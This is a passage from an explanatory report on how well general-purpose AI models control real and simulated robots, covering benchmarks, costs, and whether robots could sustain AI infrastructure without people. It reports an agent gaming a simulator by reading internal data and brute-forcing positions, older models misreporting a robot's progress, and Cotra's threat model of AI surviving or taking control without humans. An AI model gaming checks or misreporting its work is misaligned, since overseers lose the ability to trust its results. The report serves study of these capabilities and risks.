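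*CaP-X* isolates the effect of perception better, because one stage keeps the same ready-made commands and changes only the source of the positions. Success was higher with exact positions, so perception errors cause some of the failures.

*ALRM* (Gaboardi dos Santos, Khadraoui and colleagues, 2026) made the model's job even easier by providing exact positions and ready-made commands to pick up and place objects. The model only had to choose the right objects and the right order, for example when told to throw away the sourest and the biggest fruit. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in 93.5% of simulated tasks when it called the commands one at a time, and in 92.6% when it wrote code.

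| Simulated test | Help given to the model | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control of an arm, 40 tasks (Berman and colleagues) | Pictures and force readings | 5.5% |
| Direct control of an arm, 10 tasks (Berman and colleagues) | The same, plus a pointing tool | 32% |
| First-draft programs, 7 tasks (Fu and colleagues) | Basic tools for perception and movement | Just over 30% |
| Revised programs, 120 tasks (Tsui and colleagues) | Exact positions, a perfect success signal, unlimited retries | 84.9% of tasks solved eventually |
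| Picking and placing (Gaboardi dos Santos and colleagues) | Exact positions and ready-made pick and place commands | 93.5% |

The tasks in the table differ, so the size of each step is not very informative, but the trend is consistent with the comparison within *CaP-X*. A person or another program has to supply that help on a real robot.

Knowing exact positions isn't enough for tasks in which a robot must control the contact between parts, such as plugging in a cable. FAEA failed all five attempts to find a script that puts a peg in a hole, and it plugged in a charger in three of five cases. Tsui and colleagues say that the agent understood the task but couldn't align the parts closely enough with separate movement commands.

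The agent also found solutions that its designers didn't want. One of its scripts read the simulator's internal data, and another tried final positions one after another until one worked. The researchers counted both as failures. Trying positions this way is harmless in a simulator, but a real arm doing the same could break something.

### Getting a real robot to respond

A program can't move a real robot until someone connects the two, which can take most of a day. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment in which eight employees with little robotics experience tried to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The company randomly divided them into two teams of four, one with Claude and one with only the internet.

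The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without Claude completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and the robot's sensors. The team without Claude believed wrong advice online, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint. However, once it had a video connection, it was faster than the Claude team at writing a program to drive the robot and at tracking the robot's position.

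Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself. The Claude team's robot could find the ball and push it around, but at first it had trouble recognising a green ball on green artificial grass. The team once told the robot to walk at a metre a second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser caught the robot before it hit anything.

Before the experiment, Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone, but it got stuck connecting to the robot. In the second phase, in June 2026, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (*Project Fetch*, 2026) tried again with Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction, and approved commands and the move to each new task, while Claude did everything else.

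Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete four set-up tasks: connecting to the camera, connecting to the laser scanner that measures distances, writing a program to drive the robot, and tracking its position. The same tasks had taken 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. Opus 4.7 also wrote a program that detected the ball. Its total for all five tasks was 12 minutes 7 seconds, compared with 264 minutes for the team with Claude.

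The model still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. When the ball rolls off course, the next push has to be different, and people using the handheld controller learned to make such corrections after some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot's body and its connection to the computer were good enough for the task.

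The first phase compared only one team with Claude and one without, so the Claude team would have had an even chance of being faster even if Claude had made no difference. The second phase had three trials with similar times, and luck is very unlikely to explain a 19-fold difference from the faster human team. But the human teams were beginners, and an expert who knew this robot would have been much faster. Three trials are also too few to establish reliability, since a model that succeeded only half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of succeeding in all three. The results do support the claim that a model can now set up this kind of robot in minutes with hardly any help. Ilie and colleagues point out that none of the tasks involved low-level control, because the robot came with its own walking controller.

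### Training a controller

Models can also do the engineering work of training a robot controller. Berman and colleagues gave each model a graphics processor and up to four hours to train controllers for the two robots with legs, a quadruped and a humanoid. Each model chose the scoring rule, network design and training schedule. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview trained the best controllers. The more advanced models did reasonably well at making the quadruped stand up, but no model got the humanoid to stand.

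On the simpler bodies, nearly all the models did worse when they trained a controller than when they wrote one in Python. A mistake in a short program usually becomes obvious as soon as it runs, whereas the effects of a badly chosen scoring rule may not appear until the end of a long training run, when much of the time is gone. The exception was the pinball game, where only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a competent controller. The models had only four hours and at most 32 simulated robots at a time, so the humanoid results reflect that budget more than what this method could achieve.

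Researchers can also train the model that writes the programs. Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and rewarded programs that worked in simulation. Before training, the model's programs sometimes instructed the arm to put down a cube it hadn't picked up. Training raised the success rate at stacking cubes with a real Franka arm from 12% to 76%, compared with 84% for a human-written program. Each figure comes from 25 attempts. The skill carried over from simulation to the real arm because the model had learned to combine commands that work the same way in both, and other software processed the camera images.

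### Directing a ready-made controller

For the kitchen tasks, Berman and colleagues also paired each model with MolmoAct, a VLA that had learned those tasks. MolmoAct proposed every movement, and the model could accept, change or replace it. All the models completed far more tasks this way than when controlling the robot directly, but did worse than MolmoAct alone.

A little arithmetic shows why supervising a good controller is hard. Let p be the controller's success rate alone, r the share of its failures that the supervisor rescues, and s the share of its successes that the supervisor spoils. Together they succeed in

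p(1 − s) + (1 − p)r

of attempts, which is better than p only if (1 − p)r is greater than ps. If the controller succeeds 90% of the time and the supervisor spoils just 5% of those successes, the supervisor has to rescue more than 45% of the failures to be of any use. Mythos Preview lost more than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did on the familiar tasks, because it too often replaced movements that would have worked.

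If the controller always fails on its own, a general-purpose model can only improve its success rate. The researchers created three new tasks in familiar kitchen scenes, none of which MolmoAct could complete. Several models completed some of them with MolmoAct's help, and Mythos Preview completed a significant portion. Older Claude models followed MolmoAct about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, while newer ones followed it less when it was failing. Each model had only 36 attempts at these three tasks, so the result shows that a general-purpose model can succeed where the controller alone fails, but not how often this would happen in other kitchens.

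A ready-made controller can keep a mobile robot balanced, but the robot still has to find its way. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, October 2025), an early test, had six models direct a small wheeled robot in tasks related to delivering butter. Existing software mapped the area, planned routes and avoided obstacles, while the models gave commands such as "drive", "rotate" or "go to this point".

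The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of attempts. Three people who used the same commands through a web page, without knowing the building or the tasks in advance, averaged 95%. The robot and its commands were therefore adequate, and the models were the weak part. In one task, the person waiting for the robot had moved away from the place marked on the map, and no model noticed and asked where the person was. In another, most models sent the robot back to its charger before anyone had taken the butter. When the robot could travel only four metres per command, the models chose points on a straight line to the target, through walls. During testing, the robot drove off the edge of a staircase it was trying to photograph.

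Each model attempted each task only five times, so the 40% is 12 successes in 30 attempts, and all the models are now at least a year old. By July 2026, models did better at steering with a ready-made controller, though on a different test. Berman and colleagues had models steer the simulated quadruped in eleven tasks, including finding a hidden ball, crossing a maze and returning to the start after the markers along the way had disappeared. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 and Opus 4.6 scored about 40.

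In one of these tasks, the model had to plan a whole route from a map before the robot moved. Mythos Preview did well on an easy course after a single practice run, but neither it nor Opus 4.7 ever reached the end of a harder one, even after 20. The models had learned a particular sequence of movements rather than how to plan a route.

The researchers repeated some of these tests on a real Go2, but with too few runs to calculate success rates. In one test, the robot had to find a table marked with a large blue X, about 7.6 metres behind it. The most common failure was stopping more than a metre short of the table. Older models often steered the robot past the table while reporting that it was getting closer. Grok 4.1 Fast sent the robot towards the table's reflection in a glass door, and someone had to stop it.

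Another run failed because of a visual aid. A cross in the middle of the picture helped Opus 4.6 keep the robot straight in a corridor. But when a small rubbish bin appeared to the left of the cross, the model treated the way as clear. The bin was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

No model guided the robot through a full lap of the office corridors. Some missed the opening to the next corridor, while others turned the robot again after judging that it had already entered that corridor. The models made these mistakes because they had lost track of where the robot was. Faster replies would not have helped, since a quadruped with its own walking controller can stand and wait for the next instruction.

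## How often do the newest general-purpose models succeed with robots?

In tests that Berman and colleagues published in July 2026, the best model completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks when it commanded every movement of a simulated arm. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed 98% of 64 attempts at LIBERO-MAX, a related set of tasks, but only 7 of 100 attempts at desk tasks with a real two-armed robot (Du, Kuang and colleagues, *AgentRoboCritic*, 2026).

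*VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison between models because it tested several of them with the same pictures, simulated Franka arm and six tasks. When the models sent their commands straight to the arm, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7% of attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 25% and GPT-6 Astra in 93%. None of them had been trained for the robot or the tasks.

### Rehearsing each move on a virtual gripper

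Hu and colleagues also built an interface that helps weaker models much more than Astra. They used two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which are programs that let a model work with software tools over many steps. The agent operates the robot much as a person would pose an object in 3D design software. To open a drawer, for example, it goes through these steps:

1. It takes a screenshot, which contains two camera pictures and a 3D view of the scene built from depth cameras. It can turn the 3D view to look from another side.
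2. It points at the drawer handle. A cross appears on the picture, with the coordinates of the spot underneath, so the agent can check that it has found the handle and not the edge of the drawer.
3. It clicks on the handle, and a blue virtual gripper jumps to a position seven centimetres short of it. The robot has not moved yet.
4. It turns and shifts the virtual gripper, and gets a new picture after every change.
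5. When the position looks right, it sends the command, and an ordinary controller moves the robot's gripper to match the virtual one.
6. It looks at the result and plans the next move. Closing the gripper is a separate command.

A misjudged angle therefore costs another look at the screen instead of a failed grasp.

The six simulated tasks were to turn on a stove, open the middle drawer of three, put a bowl on a plate, fit a square nut over a peg, arrange seven blocks as a rainbow, and build a T from three blocks. Each model had ten attempts at each task. With the virtual gripper, GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 38% of attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 73% and GPT-6 Astra in 100%. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 43%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 65% and Claude Fable 5 in 85%. The T was the hardest task because it allows an error of only about eight millimetres. Astra built it in all ten attempts, and no other model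 built it more than four times.

Astra may still fail sometimes, even though it succeeded 60 times in a row. A model that succeeds 95% of the time would get through about one in twenty such runs without a failure.

The researchers then connected Astra to a real Stretch 4, a wheeled robot with one telescoping arm and a two-finger gripper. Astra had five attempts at each of five tasks: pulling a lamp chain, putting a toy lion from a shelf into a drawer, folding a towel diagonally, wiping a mark off a table and opening a lidded basket. It succeeded in 24 of the 25 attempts. It failed once, when it gripped the lamp's stem, which was the same silver colour as the chain.

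The real tasks were harder in some ways than the simulated ones. The robot's depth readings were sparse and noisy, so the agent worked mainly from camera pictures. The agent also had to remember where the drawer was while it fetched the lion, because the two never appeared in the same picture. While wiping the table, it moved the gripper aside to check whether the surface was clean. Because there were only 25 attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%.

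### Where the skill comes from

*Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 20 tabletop tasks, with three attempts at each. Astra controlled a simulated arm by specifying either joint angles or gripper positions. It initially succeeded about equally often with both methods, in 43–48% of attempts with joint angles and 43–45% with gripper positions.

However, Astra usually got the joint angles by deciding where the gripper should go and then writing code for inverse kinematics, the standard calculation that turns a gripper position into joint angles. It gave angles directly only about 30% of the time, mostly for simple or repeated movements. When the researchers did not allow inverse kinematics, success fell to 20% with absolute angles and 17% with changes in angle. Success also fell, from 58% to 40%, when Astra had to specify each of eight small movements instead of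 one target to reach after eight steps.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the model's strength is judging where things are, and that conventional software does the rest. Their other tests support this. Sharper pictures raised the success rate from 65% to 83%, while removing the wrist camera cut it from 65% to 30%. A written plan and a list of reminders drawn from past failures didn't help.

The model is still poor at judging where objects are. In the researchers' tests, its position estimates were off by nine centimetres on average, even with the sharpest pictures and the most reasoning. A gripper that far off would miss a cup completely. Astra presumably succeeds because it checks the camera again as the gripper gets closer and corrects the error, which would also explain why the wrist camera matters so much.

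The researchers acknowledge another possible cause of the drop to 20%. A model may be able to work out roughly how an arm should bend but have trouble writing out long lists of exact numbers. Either way, the result is encouraging for the use of existing factory arms, because inverse kinematics for them is routine. We can infer little from it about robot hands with 20 joints or about legs, where choosing a target position is only a small part of the problem. The researchers expect dexterous hands, walking and touch to require further abilities.

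With the best settings, the finished system succeeded in 83.3% of attempts across all 120 tasks in RoboLab, the set from which the first 20 came. On a real Franka arm, it stacked blocks and packed fruit in five out of five attempts each, arranged flowers in three out of five and washed dishes in two out of five. The dishwashing attempts failed because the model couldn't precisely locate a small tap switch, and the flower attempts failed because the vase opening was hard to see from the tilted wrist camera. In total, the system succeeded in 15 of these 20 attempts, compared with 7 of 20 for the same model and arm with the original settings.

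### Recovering from mistakes

Learned controllers in the LADDER benchmark often repeated a failed movement until time ran out. To find out whether GPT-6 Astra does better, Du and colleagues examined its individual actions in more than 2,700 attempts from 12 sets of tests. Astra had to state a purpose for every action, such as closing the gripper around a purple block. A second copy of Astra then compared pictures from before and after the action to judge whether it achieved that purpose.

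Half of the successful attempts contained at least one failed action, so Astra often reaches its goal by correcting itself. In one example, it closed the gripper in front of a block, noticed, opened it again, moved back and picked the block up. Astra eventually repaired 58% of all its failed actions, but the rate depended on what had gone wrong:

| Type of failure | Share later repaired |
|---|---|
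| A movement stopped short | 68% |
| The gripper missed or lost an object | 64% |
| The robot bumped into something | 59% |
| A held object or tool was out of line with its target | 36% |
| A tool touched its target but had no effect | 30% |

Poor alignment is the main problem in plugging in a connector. When Astra fitted tight parts together by sight alone, misalignment caused 75% of the failed actions in one set of tests and 86% in another. More attempts didn't help much, and the repair rate for alignment hardly rose after 30 further actions, probably because a model that can't see a one-millimetre error repeats it.

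In about a tenth of its grasping failures, Astra didn't detect that it had lost the object and went on lifting or carrying with an empty gripper.

These percentages are approximate. Human annotators checked 400 actions, and the AI judge agreed with them on the outcome of 79%. Agreement rose above 90% after the annotators reconsidered the disputed cases, but by then they knew the judge's answers, which may have influenced them. More than 80% of the failed actions came from one set of tests, RoboDojo.

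Du and colleagues found that only 0.2% of Astra's failures came from acting on the wrong object or in the wrong order. However, they compared each action with the purpose Astra had stated, not with the task, so the figure leaves out cases where the stated purpose was itself wrong. For example, if the task was to press key 3 and Astra said it would press key 7 and then did so, this didn't count as a wrong choice.

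### When the robot has to find something out first

A household robot often lacks information it needs, such as which cupboard holds the cups. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) presents ten simulated kitchen tasks in which the robot lacks this kind of information. In one, the robot has to collect objects that may be in any of up to eight closed compartments. In another, it has to sort mugs by the labels on their undersides, but each mug holds loose balls that fall out when it tips. In a third, it has to use a balance to find which of several identical-looking parcels differs in weight.

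The robot was a Franka arm on a mobile base. At each turn, the model received three camera pictures and gave one command for the arm or the base, up to a limit of 200 turns. It had to signal that it had finished by pressing a button in the kitchen, and an attempt failed if even one object was misplaced. Each of the five models made 50 attempts at each of ten tasks, for a total of 500 attempts per model.

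GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 23.2% of attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 in 13.8%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 12.2%, Claude Fable 5.1 in 11.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 2%. Much of Astra's figure came from one task, a puzzle box with sliding bolts, which it opened in 96% of attempts. It averaged 15% on the other nine tasks and never succeeded in either of the two that required searching the whole kitchen.

Physical skill was not the main obstacle. Liu and colleagues tested the necessary actions separately and told the models what they would otherwise have had to discover. Astra then succeeded in 80% of attempts. It turned over a cube every time, though it opened drawers and cabinets only half the time. The researchers traced the failures in the full tasks to four causes:

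- In 43% of Astra's failures, it never obtained the information it needed, usually because it left a drawer, box or cover unopened.
- In 23%, it had the information but made a wrong decision or didn't act on it.
- In 21%, it chose a suitable action but carried it out badly, for example by dropping an object.
- In 13%, it disturbed something else, such as the balls in a mug. Each scene with mugs included an empty bowl that could have caught the balls, but the models rarely used it.

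This division probably understates the effect of clumsiness. Opus 5.5 needed 26 turns on average to open a drawer or cabinet, so opening eight would have taken 208 turns, more than the limit. A cupboard it never opened counts as missing information, although the model may have been too slow to get to it. This explanation fits Astra less well, because Astra needed only ten turns per opening. It usually pressed the button at the end, and it was right only 27% of those times.

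### Why the results range from 0% to 100%

The lowest score comes from *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026), which used Claude Opus 5.5 to write 25 detailed simulations of physical work, including welding, wine pouring, laundry folding and chemical titration. The best models failed all 25 test tasks and averaged 0.06 out of 1 in partial credit. On an easier subset, the best model succeeded in 32% of attempts.

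The standards are high. A weld, for example, has to meet a professional welding code for size, fusion and porosity. Aggarwal and Welleck also set out to create tasks that current models can't do, which partly explains scores near zero. AI auditors check that each task is solvable, but the demonstrations behind the simulations may use artificial forces and don't have to complete a whole task. Only a teleoperation test would show how much of the failure is due to the models.

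In the table below, every row except the last is for GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | Robot | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Six tabletop tasks with the virtual gripper (Hu and colleagues) | Simulated fixed arm | 100% of 60 |
| The same six tasks without it (Hu and colleagues) | Simulated fixed arm | 93% of 60 |
| Five household tasks (Hu and colleagues) | Real mobile robot, one arm | 96% of 25 |
| RoboLab's 120 tabletop tasks (Wu and colleagues) | Simulated fixed arm | 83% |
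| Four tabletop tasks (Wu and colleagues) | Real fixed arm | 75% of 20 |
| Ten kitchen tasks with hidden information (Liu and colleagues) | Simulated mobile robot, one arm | 23% of 500 |
| RoboDojo (Du and colleagues) | Simulated robot | 22% of 2,100 |
| StationeryBench (Du and colleagues) | Real robot, two arms | 7% of 100 |
| 25 kinds of skilled work (Aggarwal and Welleck) | Various simulated robots | 0% for the best models |

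The interface explains little of this range for Astra, since the virtual gripper raised its success rate by only seven percentage points. The interface matters far more for weaker models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, whose success rate rose from 25% to 73% with the gripper.

Whether the robots were real or simulated doesn't explain the range of success rates either. Astra did nearly as well with real robots as with simulated ones in the tests by Hu and colleagues, and not much worse in those by Wu and colleagues, though the real tasks differed from the simulated ones. A moving base isn't a great obstacle by itself, because the Stretch 4 had one. Two arms aren't either, at least in simulation, where Astra succeeded in 91% of 47 attempts at RoboTwin 2.0, a set of tasks for two-armed robots.

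Most of the difference seems to come from the tasks. In tasks with high scores, the model can see everything it needs, or nearly everything, and makes a few movements that it can repeat if they fail. Scores fall when the model has to search, remember a long series of events or fit parts together precisely, and when it can't undo a mistake. Time limits also contribute to the difference. Hu and colleagues allowed an hour or more for each simulated attempt, which was long enough for many corrections.

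StationeryBench has the most worrying result for anyone who hopes to use real machines. It is from Robocurve, which publishes open-source tests of AI models that control robots. Astra took about 15 actions per attempt and failed at about four of them. It recovered from only 32% of those failures, compared with 58% across all the tests. A third of the failures were movements that stopped short, which the model, the robot or its motion software can cause. Du and colleagues give no score for a person operating the same robot, so we can't tell how much of the 7% result is due to the model and how much to the robot and its software.

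### Is the comparison with robot-trained models fair?

General-purpose models now beat many models trained specifically for robots. On RoboLab's 120 tasks, Wu and colleagues' system had a success rate of 83.3%, compared with 42.9% for the best robot-trained model they list and 28% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Du and colleagues compared Astra with π0.5 on tasks from five other sets, and Astra completed every task that π0.5 completed, plus others that π0.5 did not.

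Nobody had trained the robot models for these tasks, although their makers expect buyers to do so. In RoboChallenge, π0.5 did more than twice as well when it was trained separately for each task. The comparison is fair for someone who wants a new job done today and has no demonstrations to train a model on, but not for a factory that needs the same part loaded all year, because the factory would train its controller first.

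Astra also gets far more time for each decision. Its median was 31.9 seconds, against 0.11 seconds for π0.5. The simulator waits for each command, so the delay does not hurt Astra's performance.

Liu and colleagues trained π0.5 for their kitchen tasks with 500 demonstrations of each. It succeeded in 2% of attempts at the puzzle box and in none at the other nine tasks. But these tasks suit it badly, because it keeps no memory of what it has seen and the test kitchens had styles missing from its training. Repeating one job in one place would better test its strengths.

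Combining the two kinds of model has had mixed results. When a robot-trained model proposed each action and Astra corrected it, success on Wu and colleagues' 20 tasks rose from 90% to 96.7%, but that is only four more successes in 60 attempts and could be chance. When Astra could instead hand control to the robot-trained model, success fell to 58.3%, because Astra handed over most of the work even when the other model was doing it badly.

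### What an attempt costs

In the simulated tests by Hu and colleagues, a successful attempt with GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $3.20 in model fees, ranging from $1.00 for turning on the stove to $7.60 for the rainbow of blocks. At a wage of $20 an hour, $3.20 pays for almost ten minutes of work. A person can turn a stove knob in two seconds, which costs about one cent at that wage.

Harder tasks cost much more per success, because the owner also pays for the failed attempts. In the kitchen tasks, one attempt by Astra cost $11.29 and took 54 minutes. Astra succeeded 23.2% of the time, so each success cost $48.70 and took nearly four hours. The same money would pay a worker at $20 an hour for almost two and a half hours, or one of Telexistence's remote operators in Manila for at least three working days. GPT-6.1 Sol was cheaper, at $16.30 per success, but took more than eight hours for each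 one. These figures exclude the cost of the robot and of the person who has to put the kitchen back in order after a failed attempt.

The scripts Liu and colleagues wrote to demonstrate the tasks took an average of 4.4 minutes per task, including time spent searching. A person working at the same speed would cost about $1.50 for each one.

Most of Astra's 54 minutes were spent waiting for the model's replies. The robot was active for only 10.4 minutes of simulated time, a little over twice as long as in the scripted demonstrations. Much faster replies would therefore bring the model close to a useful working speed on the same robot, even if its movements didn't improve. Better models need not cost more to use. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, Astra succeeded more often than Claude Opus 4.8 and cost less than a third as much per success, partly because it needed fewer steps.

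For a job that will be done thousands of times, Hu and colleagues suggest using a general-purpose model to produce demonstrations for training a faster controller, instead of having the model control every repetition. Wang and colleagues collected 200 demonstrations for each task. At $3.20 each, that many would cost $640 to produce with the model. A person operating the robot remotely, at two minutes per demonstration and $20 an hour, would produce them for about $130. On these figures, the model is worth its price only where people are scarce or the robot can work through the night.

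## Could existing machines do the physical work an AI system might need?

The physical work an AI system might need ranges from doing an afternoon's experiment to running a chip plant, and how much of it existing machines can do varies greatly by task.

Running an experiment is the least demanding physical work an AI system might need, at least in a laboratory that already has the equipment. Claude did much of this work in the pilots of the Model Hardware Standard, with people on hand to deal with physical problems. The instruments stood close together, the samples were small, and a failed run wasted little.

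Moving goods takes far more machines, but many of them already exist. Amazon's robots carry shelves and carts around warehouses, and driverless vehicles can cover some of the distance between buildings. People still have to do the work at either end of the journey, such as loading a truck or carrying a parcel upstairs.

Keeping a data centre running is harder because much of the work is repair. A technician has to find the failed part and swap it without disturbing the parts around it, and other people do the same for the cooling system, the transformers and the power station. Replacing everything that wears out is hardest. Making new chips requires a chip plant, which needs machine tools, chemicals and very pure silicon, and producing those requires refineries and mines.

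### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has proposed a milestone at the far end of this range. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines it as an AI population that could survive and keep copying itself indefinitely without people. The population includes its chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that maintain that industry. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes the test as whether the AI systems could carry on and multiply if every human suddenly died.

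Under this definition, the machines have to be in place, so ability alone isn't enough. An AI that could run a power station doesn't count if people still maintain it. Cotra chose the milestone for its connection with human extinction, since an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would soon shut down too. She adds that AI systems might take control of the world while still depending on people for physical work.

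In another Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra describes three thresholds of automation. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce something in it without people, even if very badly. Farming has not reached it, because if all farm workers vanished today, the tractors would stand still and output would fall to zero, however much tractors add to the harvest when people drive them. At "parity", losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. To be self-sufficient, AI systems would need only adequacy, but they would need it in every industry they depend on.

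In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra debated when AI will become self-sufficient with Timothy Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that it will exist within 20 years, and a 10–20% chance that it never will.

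Cotra believes that poor control limits robots more than poor hardware does, as it did with self-driving cars. She expects companies to automate chip production because demand for AI chips is outrunning supply. She also expects training on a wide range of physical tasks to produce general skill, as training on varied text did for language models.

Lee also has doubts about the robots' bodies. He thinks humanoids are far from matching human hands, and that battery life, breakdowns and repair costs will hold them back even longer. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out isn't worth buying. His favourite example is Starship, whose delivery robots are boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour. They worked well six years ago, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere,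 and the delay isn't due to a missing invention.

The evidence on robot hardware partly supports each view. People operating robot arms remotely can do many household tasks that programs can't, which favours Cotra's view that control is scarcer than hardware. But some robot hands fail after about 50 heavy grasps, a hardware problem that no controller can fix.

They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. His reason is that thousands of workers know the quirks and settings of particular machines. Cotra replies that AI companies will have trained their systems on this work because it is profitable, or that the systems will be clever enough to learn it by trial and error.

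Claude's work on QuEra's laser was a small test of her second answer, since Claude improved on the specialists' recovery script by trial and error. But each attempt was quick and harmless, and its result was clear. In a chip plant, a wafer passes through hundreds of steps over weeks, so a wrong setting may not show up until long afterward. Trial and error would still work there, but much more slowly.

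### Replacing a failed server

In an older article in his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee wrote that few if any robots could repair overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. Driverless trucks have since weakened his claim about driving. Server replacement is a good test of his other claims, because data-centre owners are rich, control their buildings and have strong reasons to automate.

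If a server in an AI data centre stops responding, software can detect this without a robot. The internet company Cloudflare has hardware in 310 cities, and its *Autonomous hardware diagnostics and recovery at scale* describes automating the detection and management of server failures.

A robot then has to reach the rack, which is easy on a flat floor. Jacobs's *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* describes a data centre in Utah where several Boston Dynamics quadrupeds, costing $175,000 to $300,000 each, check equipment and look for overheating. These robots only inspect, and Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* also describes inspection as the main practical use in the near term.

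The robot can find the right server among dozens of identical ones by reading a label or a warning light. Meta is testing robots to track inventory and inspect failures, according to tbreak.

For about a year, Meta has been testing a pair of two-armed robots on cable work at its Iowa campus, under human supervision, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) reports that the equipment in Meta's trials comes from Watney Robotics, Kinova and ABB. The robots can be slower than technicians, according to Techstrong IT. Microsoft has gone a little further in the laboratory, where one robot arm moved cables out of the way while a second plugged a transceiver, a small network connector, into the port behind them.

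Pulling out a whole server is harder than replacing a drive. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* for one of its server racks allows only trained technicians to replace the trays that hold the processors, but doesn't restrict who can replace some of the drives. If a tray weighs 25 kilograms and its centre is 60 centimetres from the robot's shoulder, holding it takes about 150 newton-metres of torque. The UR5e arms Microsoft used are rated for five kilograms. A stronger arm could hold the tray, but it would need a heavy base that fits in the aisle.

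Carrying the server away is easier. Meta demonstrated a self-driving robot in 2023 that could move entire racks, and has since deployed some of its earlier robots in Iowa and Virginia, according to TechRadar. A robot then has to slide the replacement in straight until the connectors at the back engage. No camera can see them, so the robot has to work by feel, much as it does when plugging in a cable. Finally, software starts the server and tests it.

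| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the rack | Shown by robots | Patrols in data centres, per Jacobs |
| Identify the unit | Shown by software; robots are on trial | Automated diagnostics, per Cloudflare; Meta's inspection tests, per tbreak |
| Release the cables | Shown only under human supervision | Meta's two-armed robots, per TechRadar |
| Slide the server out | Not shown in an ordinary rack | Meta's trials include reseating parts, per TechRadar, which is a smaller job |
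| Carry it away | Shown by robots | Movement of whole racks, per TechRadar |
| Fit the new one | Not shown in an ordinary rack | Two laboratory arms inserted a transceiver, per Microsoft |
| Test it | Shown by software | Automated diagnostics, per Cloudflare |

Lee's claim therefore still holds for a whole server in an ordinary rack, though several of the steps no longer need a person. Changing the rack may also eliminate the steps that robots can't yet do. In September 2025, the Japanese company SoftBank announced a cable-free rack designed so that robots can install and remove servers, according to Robotics and Automation News' *SoftBank develops ‘robot-friendly’ server rack to enable automation at data centers*. Drives are also easier for robots to handle. Data Center Dynamics' *Google tests robots for managing data center hard drives and equipment* reports on trials at Google, and HCLTech's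 *Kinetic AI.DCOps* advertises drive replacement by a robot with a remote operator on call, but gives no results.

One Meta employee fears that robots could replace 80% of the company's data-centre technicians. Even then, the data centres would still need the other 20%. Workers complain that the robots spend too much time charging.

The number of robots needed would not be a problem. If a site has 100,000 servers and one in 20 needs hands-on repair each year, that is about 14 repairs a day. A slow robot that takes two hours per repair and spends half its time charging could do six a day, so three robots would be enough. Data centres also employ few people. Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* cites an estimate that an AI data centre typically employs 15 to 300 workers.

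A data centre could go without repairs for a while. If 5% of the working servers fail each year and nobody repairs them, 77% still work after five years and 60% after ten. Old hardware fails more often, so the real figures would be lower, but the decline would still take years, whereas a power cut would stop all the servers at once.

Keeping the power on is therefore the more urgent job, and existing robots are less suited to it. Somebody has to deliver fuel or clean solar panels, replace pumps and transformers, and climb to broken lines after storms. The equipment is outdoors, spread over a whole region, and made by many manufacturers over several decades, so a robot that can service 100,000 identical servers in one hall would be no help with a broken power line.

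### How many bodies?

The mines and factories that supply the data centre involve far more people than the site itself. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana will cost about $50 billion, and Information Age reports that it will provide 7,500 jobs during construction and 1,000 afterwards. If every $50,000 of that cost pays for a year of someone's work somewhere in the world, the project takes a million years of work. Replacing everything every five years would keep about 200,000 people working continuously, and fifty such sites would need ten million people.

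This calculation is crude, because part of the price is profit for the chip companies and buildings last longer than five years. But it gives roughly the same order of magnitude as Cotra's guess that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems. Her guess isn't based on a count, and she would like someone to map who does what in the whole chain.

Official statistics give an upper limit. The International Labour Organization estimates that roughly 800 million people worldwide work in industry, which covers mining, manufacturing, construction and utilities. The United States has about 13 million workers in manufacturing, 8 million in construction and 600,000 in mining and logging. If two-thirds of industrial workers worldwide work with their hands or operate machines, that is about 530 million people.

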